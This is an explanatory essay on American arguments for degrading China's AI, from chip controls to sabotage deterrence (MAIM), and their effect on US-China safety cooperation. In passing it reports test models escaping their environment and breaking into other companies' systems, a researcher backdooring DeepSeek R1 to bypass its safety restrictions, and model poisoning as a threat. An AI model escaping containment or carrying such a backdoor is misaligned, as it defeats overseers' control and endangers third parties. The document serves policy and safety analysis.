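# Arguments for Degrading Rivals' AI and Their Effect on US-China Safety Cooperation

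## What it means to degrade a rival's AI, and what cooperation is at stake

A state degrades a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) when it deliberately makes that AI weaker, slower or less reliable. Methods range from refusing to sell chips to bombing a data center. Since 2025, some American strategists have argued that the United States should prepare such measures against China, its closest competitor in AI, or that the two countries will end up threatening each other with them. The two governments have also been discussing shared AI dangers in official talks that began in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they agreed on a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Chinese officials who would receive those warnings can also read what Americans publish about disabling Chinese AI.

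The case for interfering with a rival's AI starts from what many developers expect to build: AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and then superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that progress in AI could give one state a decisive military advantage, so other states might go to great lengths to interfere with that progress. The race is close enough for delay to matter. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent, yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023.

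### The ladder of measures

Degradation takes two broad forms, denial and sabotage. Denial means withholding inputs such as chips, tools or a model's answers, without touching the rival's systems. Sabotage means damaging or disrupting those systems by covert, cyber or physical means. The American measures stood as follows in early December 2026, ordered from mildest to most violent.

| Measure | Status against Chinese AI | Who speaks for it |
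|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips | Practiced | The US government, in binding rules |
| Countermeasures against distillation | Practiced by companies, encouraged by government | US AI companies and security agencies |
| Covert disruption | No confirmed case | Private authors |
| Open cyberattack | Official threats against "adversaries" in general, none against AI projects | The White House for the general threat, private authors for AI |
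| Physical attack | Only proposed | Think-tank and private authors |

Chips come first because training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and the best come from American companies such as Nvidia. Under older export controls, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia processors in a foreign data center without importing any. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Sellers now need a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department also added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, through which it thinks chips leak. The US government openly aims to slow Chinese AI by refusing to supply it. The department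 wrote that the restrictions "will undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

Denying Chinese developers computing power seems to slow them down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Its competitor Z.AI had already missed a November release date. But in the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size, so a shortage of chips may also push Chinese engineers to build more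 efficient models.

Washington treats denial as negotiable, too. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June 2026 the administration held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, to avoid friction with Beijing, even though an interagency panel had approved the additions.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often use it legitimately, but American companies object when a competitor does it through fake accounts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 such accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies respond by detecting and banning the accounts and by redesigning their products. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight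 Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began to restrict how users can edit a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also recommended that when a provider is highly confident that a request is malicious distillation, it should subtly alter the answer without telling the user. Hsiao (2026) highlighted this unusual recommendation in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*.

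That advice blurs the line between denial and sabotage. A provider that blocks an account withholds a service, while one that quietly worsens its answers supplies defective material that it expects a Chinese developer to build into a model. This isn't sabotage in the usual sense, because the provider acts only on its own servers, but an engineer in Beijing whose model comes out worse may not care about the difference. The advice is probably the closest any US agency has come in public to recommending covert degradation of Chinese AI.

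Covert disruption means damaging a rival's systems while hiding who did it, or that it was deliberate. No confirmed case against an American or Chinese AI project has come to light, though a successful operation might never be discovered. States do have experience with other targets. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has followed a doctrine called "persistent engagement", under which it disrupts hostile hackers' infrastructure before they can use it. Ferren, in *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, credits the doctrine with successes against Islamic State propaganda and ransomware gangs. He doubts that it works against China, where access to networks is scarce and each operation must be painstakingly prepared for a single target. Ferren is writing about Chinese hacking groups, so his point applies to AI laboratories only by analogy, but scarce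 access would hamper an attack on either.

China has also intruded into American infrastructure, in the campaign known as Volt Typhoon, which Ferren reads as preparation for wartime disruption. Subtler interference is harder to attribute. Some people have linked local opposition to American data centers to Chinese influence campaigns. In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), Hannas and Chang considered both that opposition and an alleged Chinese intelligence approach to Nvidia's chief executive, and cautioned that the episodes are not evidence of a coordinated campaign.

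An open cyberattack is one that the attacker acknowledges or makes little effort to hide. The United States has used such attacks to support its armed forces. For example, after the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, President Trump spoke of blacking out much of Caracas. Physical attacks on a rival's AI projects have so far only been discussed. In September 2026, a former Obama administration official raised the option of military strikes on Chinese data centers in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (Wilkins 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

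### Official and unofficial doctrine

A sabotage doctrine is a public statement of when and why a state would, or should, sabotage a rival's AI. Anyone can publish an opinion on what a state should do, but only its government can announce what it would do. No government has publicly declared such a policy.

The official text most open to such a reading is *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on March 6, 2026. In it, the administration promises to adopt "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* treats this line as a turn toward using autonomous systems for attack as well as defense. As worded, the line makes AI the tool and other people's networks the target. Ferren's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* notes that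 the administration also commits "the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations" to defeating threats before they reach American networks.

Foreign AI is a target elsewhere in the strategy. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes a passage on countering "the spread of foreign AI platforms that censor, surveil, and mislead their users". The passage is about who adopts Chinese products. In the same part of the strategy, the administration wants to use diplomacy to persuade other countries to adopt American AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

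The US cyber strategy neither commits the United States to attacking a Chinese laboratory nor rules it out, because data centers run on networks and a reader in Beijing may fairly assume that "adversary" includes China. The strategy never mentions China by name. *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that the omission may have been deliberate, ahead of meetings between Trump and President Xi.

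A later and more specific presidential memorandum, from August 2026, sets up a program for private companies to conduct cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that the definition of these groups leaves out any that are an institutional part of a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, which would seem to exclude state laboratories. A group with looser ties to a government could still qualify as a target.

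The explicit talk of sabotaging AI comes from outside government. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, recommends that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher mostly analyze this kind of strategy. They describe a "Threat of Sabotage" world in which AI advances slowly because states threaten each other's projects. They think this world stays stable only while each side can see what the other is building and can disrupt it, and they rate its risk of war as high. They would prefer an internationally agreed halt, and ask how states might get from mutual threats to an agreement with verification.

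Former officials are harder to classify, since a foreign reader may wonder whether they speak for friends still in office. Coverage of the CNAS report described the source in different ways. Wilkins's headline identified the speaker by his old government job. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, correctly attributed the idea to an American think tank, under a headline that called it "reckless in the extreme". Chinese readers had the story by the morning of September 4, the same month the two governments agreed on the incident line.

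### Why a public doctrine differs from a secret capability

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. The other side has to know about the threat, believe it, and believe that it can avoid the harm by holding back. Advocates of deterring a race to superintelligence therefore have a reason to speak publicly, or at least to make sure that Beijing hears them.

A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that may arise later, while a preemptive attack targets an enemy about to strike. Destroying a data center because it might one day produce AGI would be preventive. A state planning such an attack benefits from surprise and has little reason to announce it, although it may want its legislators and allies to accept the idea beforehand. A published argument for attack can therefore look like a warning meant to restrain China or an effort to prepare American opinion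 for war.

A public argument for degrading a rival's AI can reach the rival's military, public and negotiators. The military can respond by hiding and hardening its AI projects. The public may come to see an agreement with Washington as submission. Negotiators have to explain at home why they would tell a possible attacker anything about the country's computers. A secret capability to degrade AI has fewer of these effects while it stays secret, but it may not stay secret for long.

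American officials act as if some of this matters, but not consistently. Besides delaying the blacklist, the administration paused planned sanctions over a Chinese espionage campaign because it wanted to protect trade talks, according to Ferren. Yet in April 2026, weeks before Trump was due in Beijing, the White House accused Chinese groups of stealing American AI capabilities on an industrial scale, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

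### The cooperation at stake

Shared safety standards require the least of either side. The two countries might agree on how to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, or on which results should delay its release. Each has to reveal its methods and perhaps some results, but not its models or the location of its computers. A good test also protects the country that runs it, even if the other cheats. Each must still believe that the other did not design the standard to slow it down. The engineers also need legal permission to talk, which is why the Just Security proposal to blacklist Chinese developers over distillation includes an exception for AI safety dialogues.

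To report an incident, a state has to disclose a failure, often before it understands the cause. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing, including a prototype meant only for internal use, escaped their test environment and broke into other companies' systems through previously unknown software flaws. A full report of such an event to a foreign government would reveal that the prototype exists, what it can do and which flaws it found. The receiving state has to trust that the report is honest, and it will rarely learn of incidents the other side did not report. When sabotage is plausible, the reporting state must also consider that the receiving state may have caused the failure.

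Verification means checking that another state keeps a commitment, through inspection, monitoring or technical devices. It requires the most disclosure: where the large data centers are, how many chips they hold, and some information about what those chips are computing. But it also reduces the need to rely on the other side's word. The disclosure creates a transparency-security trade-off, because information that proves compliance can also help an attacker. An inspected state therefore needs some assurance that the inspectors' notes will not be used to choose targets.

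In these disputes, trust can mean belief in the other side's good intentions, or confidence that it will keep a particular bargain, whether from self-interest, fear of detection or fear of the consequences. A state can have the second without the first, and verification is meant to make that possible. The distillation proposal in Just Security assumes bad faith throughout, but would still ease the pressure on Chinese companies in exchange for "verifiable commitments" to stop distilling. Incident reporting depends more on belief in good intentions, because so little of it can be checked.

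Governments can work toward all three in talks between officials, which diplomats call Track I. Track II talks involve only non-officials, such as scholars and retired diplomats, who can try out ideas without committing anyone. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and non-officials. Sabotage proposals tend to come from think tanks and former officials, the same groups that Track II draws on, so a Chinese participant may meet someone who has written such a proposal.

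Strategists disagree about what happens when Americans publicly argue for disabling Chinese AI, or when the US government adopts that argument. Some think it makes China more willing to accept common standards, report its accidents and open its data centers to checks. Others think it makes China less willing, and a third group thinks it makes little difference. A fourth group thinks any loss of cooperation is worth bearing.

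## The view that a threat of sabotage can support cooperation

The best-known argument that threats of sabotage could help rivals cooperate is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that great powers will end up threatening each other's AI projects anyway. It recommends that governments make the standoff orderly by agreeing on limits and increasing inspections, so that neither side has to guess what the other will tolerate.

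The proposal does not appear to have been revised in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), written in October of that year, still cites the original version. The fullest later defense is *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Khoja, who works at the same center as Hendrycks, has said that it perhaps argues for AI deterrence better than the original paper.

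### The argument, step by step

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if only one state had superintelligence, it would keep inventing new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. They think it might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises of restraint would not reassure anyone, because the state could break them once it was strong enough. And if it lost control of its superintelligence, it would endanger every other country as well as itself. Rivals therefore have reason to fear a state's attempt to build superintelligence whether it succeeds or fails.

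American and Chinese models are only months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a short lead could quickly grow into dominance of this kind through an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has speculated about doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. At that speed, a competitor a few months behind might never catch up.

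A state that believed this would rather disable the project than live with the result. According to Fortune (2025), Schmidt said in a keynote in Washington in June 2025 that a competitor six months behind would have to consider bombing the leader's data centers. States can start preparing milder measures long before their leaders reach that conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands are already tasked with spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

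AI projects are also easy targets for now. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but only with time and money it would rather put into the race.

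If each side expects the other to sabotage its AI projects, neither gains much by racing. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, but they describe the choice it would present to the United States. The country could keep racing and risk Chinese strikes, or it could negotiate a slower pace that bound both countries. According to the argument, it would negotiate if war were bad enough.

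In that example China makes the threat because the United States is ahead. But MAIM applies to both countries, so Americans would also have to leave their own data centers vulnerable and give up the hope of winning outright. An American government that threatened Chinese projects while fortifying its own would not be following MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues also deny that they are calling for attacks.

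### Acting before the fact

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's project while it is still under way, before anyone has used a superintelligence to attack. MAIM therefore does not require weapons that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the saboteur can even stay anonymous, because a developer who expects to lose a training run has reason to hesitate whoever is responsible.

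They also say that MAIM only needs to hold off a race for "some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to hold for generations.

Under MAIM, a government has to act first, after deciding from incomplete evidence that another country's research has become intolerable. Nuclear planners mostly avoided this problem because a government that relies on retaliation can wait for an unmistakable event, such as missiles in the air. Hendrycks and Khoja call acting first "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Much of what they describe would be preventive rather than preemptive, since the danger might still be months or years away. The comparison is also incomplete because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

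### From threats to verified limits

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that a state is unlikely to halt its own research because of a promise if it cannot tell whether its rival has halted too or do anything about cheating. Each side has some ability to detect a violation by spying and to stop it by sabotage. Governments can then build on these crude tools with escalation ladders, transparency and verification, which Hendrycks and Khoja call "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements".

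An escalation ladder is a sequence of increasingly severe responses. A state would begin with mild disruption and signal what would trigger a harsher response, so that its rival could back down before anyone considered a missile strike. It would tie its threats to especially dangerous activities, above all a recursion, and keep discussing the limits as the technology changed. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone writing as a co-author of the MAIM paper suggests doing this through official talks, Track II dialogues and confidence-building measures (modest steps such as notifications or hotlines).

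Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They advise against fortifying AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. They also want states to be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, so that no one attacks a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot. For this they propose checks on where chips are, AI-assisted inspections, and off-switches that states would control jointly.

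Hendrycks and Khoja write that "states are not going to rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause", and they expect fear of sabotage to supply one. A country whose data centers are at risk can lower the risk by showing that nothing alarming is happening inside them. Reluctant states "may still be pressured through deterrence into stabilizing win-win arrangements". Over time, inspections would replace some spying, and deterrence would "mature into a system of international verification". Hendrycks and colleagues envision a détente in which AI would improve AI only under supervision.

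This is a plausible account of why a frightened state might welcome inspectors. But it rests on incentives alone and includes no case in which threats of sabotage led two nuclear powers to accept verified limits. The same fear could make a state hide its computers, especially if it suspects that inspection reports would help an attacker. MAIM also offers little help with incident reporting. Under MAIM, the risk of losing control of an AI is a reason for rivals to interfere, so a government that reported an escaped AI might give its rival a justification for sabotage.

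Analysts at the think tank RAND have called threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defense. If Washington made such a threat and called it self-defense, Beijing might not agree.

### Can each side see enough?

MAIM depends on each government knowing roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that either will know this. Governments can track chips, computing power and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations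 said it had surprised them.

Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might come too fast for anyone to respond, that intelligence services would have to follow dozens of sites at many companies, and that the spying itself could raise tensions. An agent who measures a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods, and the laboratory cannot tell which was the purpose. Arnold adds that a government that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is.

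Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistook this for a rush to build superintelligence, it might attack without cause. If it missed a powerful new model design, it might act too late. Arnold thinks both governments might feel pressure to strike first, since each would know that the other faced the same uncertainty.

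Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that their transparency measures would reduce it. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the whole problem, but it does not show that the two sides are better informed with a public threat than without one. A threatened state has an obvious reason to conceal more. Arnold himself thinks MAIM could work if its advocates fixed these gaps. In AI Frontiers, he suggests that governments track talent, energy and algorithms as well as hardware.

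### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney see no event in AI as clear as a nuclear launch, because a country could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have specified a threshold, the recursion, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example. If talks fail to settle the matter, they say, a state can use early, limited sabotage to signal to a rival that it has gone too far.

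In a critique of MAIM published with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years in most projections, and that states could agree to draw the line earlier if waiting for a recursion proved too late.

Events in 2026 have made it seem harder to say when the recursion begins. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people, but laboratories can move gradually from one to the other. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering. Chinese developers talk openly about automating AI research. The developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, wants its next model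 to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Companies in both countries treat such automation as a normal engineering goal, which makes it an awkward trigger for sabotage.

### Would sabotage work for long?

A developer can rebuild a sabotaged data center or move its work elsewhere. It can also spread training over many sites or put computers underground, and its researchers would still have their algorithms after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that a state could not count on sabotage the way it can count on a nuclear weapon to destroy its target.

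MAIM's defenders answer mainly that the most advanced AI work still depends on concentrated hardware, and that dispersing or burying it slows a developer down, which gives others time to catch up. A second commenter under the article, also defending MAIM, adds that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data center while it was still being built. That would make the threat more effective, but would also extend it from dangerous AI to buildings that might one day house such AI.

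Abecassis and the RAND analysts raise a more basic doubt about whether the threat would deter a state from racing. A state would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or raced and was sabotaged, so a determined government may decide that it might as well race.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even then. Threats tied to a recursion might push the racing state toward safer methods, and the cost of defending its data centers would slow it down. They say that if it fortified them and refused all talks, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This last inference seems unreliable, because a country that has heard foreigners discuss bombing its data centers may fortify them simply because it takes the threat seriously.

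### Would anyone believe the threat?

Attacking a nuclear power's most valuable industry is very dangerous, so the target may think the threat is a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most people also still see training an AI model as legitimate and a missile strike on a data center as an outrage.

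Rendall and colleagues share much of this doubt. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if it could clearly see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. The threat may therefore be weakest now, when there is still time to negotiate, and become believable only in an emergency.

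Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state can also start with small acts of disruption, which are more credible threats than a missile strike.

For MAIM to work, Chinese leaders must also take superintelligence seriously, and the evidence that they do is mixed. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. In November 2026, however, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. This warning supports the part of MAIM that concerns loss of control, but a government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to cooperate even without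 a threat of sabotage.

### Delaney's three claims

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later concluded that it was both and separated the two. He breaks the prediction into three claims, each assuming the earlier ones are true, and gives his own probability for each. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging.

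| Claim | Delaney's probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow fast once AI automates research | Even superintelligence might not overcome China's nuclear deterrent |
| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | About 60% | China would not trust American promises to respect its sovereignty | China would fear retaliation |
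| The United States then backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Hawks might see a settlement as weakness |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that a MAIM standoff will slow AI by at least six months. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and the claims affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

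*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, also aims for much more than a six-month slowdown. Delaney treats whether the standoff would last for years as a further question. He thinks the answer depends on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to cheat before the other did. On his numbers, the chance that threats lead to durable, verified limits must therefore be lower than 25 percent. He does agree with the paper that both countries would want good verification once they were in such a standoff.

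The recommendation depends on values as well as forecasts. Someone who thinks researchers need many more years to make superintelligence safe may accept some risk of strikes to slow it down, while someone who fears nuclear war above all will not. The recommendation also depends on how bad one thinks a future shared with China would be, compared with one the United States dominates.

These preferences lead to opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM might want American laboratories to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that China could see what they were doing and would have less drastic ways to stop them than a missile strike. An opponent would harden the data centers and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research on verification, which would make an agreement possible if either came to want one.

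### The "Threat of Sabotage" regime

The "Threat of Sabotage" regime, Barnett and Scher's version of such a standoff, could arise without any agreement. They are unsure how likely it is and note that most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime.

Stability depends on visibility, the ability to disrupt, and what they call breakout time, which is the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level that others tolerate. Rivals must be able to notice and respond in less time than that. Governments could make stability more likely by seeing more, getting better at disruption or slowing a breakout. To see more, they could allow each other some monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly over each other's territory. To slow a breakout, they could dismantle data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty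 of 1922.

A country with a model that can automate AI research may be able to break out quickly, even with few chips. Barnett and Scher think that states might have to delete such models and go back to weaker ones, and that this would be hard to verify.

The security of AI projects also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to spy on the projects and sabotage them. Even if countries found the right level, it might not last, because defenders learn from each attack and saboteurs could eventually run out of methods that work.

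Escalation also needs to be managed, and Barnett and Scher want no large jumps in severity from one response to the next, clear ways to step back, and emergency channels between governments. Even in a perfectly managed standoff, two countries that had somehow convinced each other that neither sought dominance could still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

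Barnett and Scher also propose early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines, or a system for tracking every AI chip. Without such agreements, they warn, states may be unable to trust each other not to run hidden projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals toward transparency, but if Barnett and Scher are right, rivals may have to agree on some transparency before the threat can be stable.

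## The view that the United States should be ready to slow or stop China's AI

Supporters of MAIM want both countries to stay vulnerable, so that neither can win a race to superintelligence. Other American strategists want the United States to win that race, or at least not to lose it. They would slow China's AI to protect the American lead, and some would prepare harsher measures in case China pulls ahead. Several also favor talks with Beijing alongside the competition.

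### Preparing for a Chinese breakthrough

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, was the source of that September's headlines about bombing Chinese data centers. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what the US and Chinese governments would do. He does not predict whether or when it will arrive.

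Their choices would change over four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart, because AGI may not arrive as a distinct event that outsiders can observe. That would be a serious problem for anyone planning an attack, since the case for attacking depends on knowing how close China is to AGI.

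In a passage that Wilkins quotes, Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" through infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to 观察者网, he also discusses military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has built one. He concedes that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (2026).

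Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. But the United States currently leads by some months, so if falling behind justifies sabotage, China has a stronger case for it than the United States does.

Stokes's nine recommendations are milder than the headlines, of which The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) is typical. None of the nine, grouped by purpose below, is to strike anything.

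| Purpose | What Stokes recommends |
|---|---|
| Contain China | Keep American resources and technology from aiding Chinese AI; limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure |
| Prepare to intervene | Run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI |
| Catch up if behind | Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first |
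| Watch | Track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds |
| Talk | Create diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, with AGI on the agenda |
| Strengthen the United States and its partners | Balance near- and long-term AI bets; offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy; cushion the effects of AGI on society |

A scenario exercise is a modest request, and it might well persuade officials that intervention is a bad idea. But Stokes went further at an online event on September 3, saying that agencies including the Defense Department and the NSA should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. A government that has rehearsed an attack and gathered intelligence for it is closer to being able to carry it out, whatever it intends.

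The proposed theft of AGI technology is easier to defend than a strike, since copying a system leaves it running. Stokes thinks China's record of taking American intellectual property would justify the theft. He admits that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organized to collect technological secrets.

Much of the rest of *Superpowers and AGI* weakens the case for attacking. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. It would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and a government would have to turn that into wealth or military strength, which might sometimes be unworkable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar argument about military uses. It argues that armies adapt because war is so competitive, which limits the easy victories available even to a perfect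 intelligence, and that the advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate. If these arguments are right, an attack would risk war with a nuclear power to prevent an uncertain loss.

Stokes also doubts that China is racing toward AGI in the way American companies are. He says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not yet the "North Star" of Chinese AI and might never be. An American president could therefore consider war over a project that matters less to Beijing than to Washington.

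Stokes also wants cooperation. He expects rivalry and the need for some coordination to remain in constant tension, and thinks officials should manage that tension rather than choose between "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation". He lists large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could alter the balance of power, so officials would have a serious risk to discuss through the diplomatic channels he recommends. He does not make these channels a condition for preparing the other options, or vice versa.

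### The charge that China already sabotages American AI

Stokes prepares for something China might do, but the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that China is already attacking American AI. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood, who directs the institute's work on AI, describes a coordinated campaign by Chinese companies and the Communist Party and urges the US government to "go on offense" to counter and deter it. He made much the same case to a House committee on the day the paper was published, April 16, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026).

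The evidence of theft is substantial. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on fourteen counts for stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets. Ding stole them after an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers, intending to benefit China's national AI program. A Chinese hacking group has also tried to break into OpenAI by sending its employees phishing emails.

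There is much less evidence of sabotage. Mahmood describes what China could do, such as corrupting a model's training data so that the model misbehaves ("model poisoning"), destroying work in progress or taking data centers offline. But Mahmood gives no example of China doing any of this to an American developer, and writes that China "may soon" turn to sabotage. The main example of a step China has already taken to slow the United States is making DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports, which keeps Chinese talent at home but doesn't sabotage any American work.

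Mahmood describes one real case of poisoning, and it involved a Chinese model. In 2025 a Western researcher, working alone and at almost no cost, planted a hidden flaw in DeepSeek's R1 that let him bypass its safety restrictions. Mahmood infers that Chinese intelligence, with far more money and perhaps agents inside American companies, could do much worse to American models. This is a reasonable warning about how vulnerable AI models are, but it isn't evidence that China has sabotaged one. A Chinese analyst could use the same case to warn Beijing about American sabotage.

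For all the talk of offense, the measures Mahmood requests are defensive or analytical. The policy brief asks for five:

- common practices for resisting distillation, with more sharing of information between government and industry
- legal protection for employees who report security weaknesses
- minimum security standards for AI developers
- exercises in which the NSA simulates attacks on American companies to find their weaknesses
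- a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint assessment, on Chinese AI

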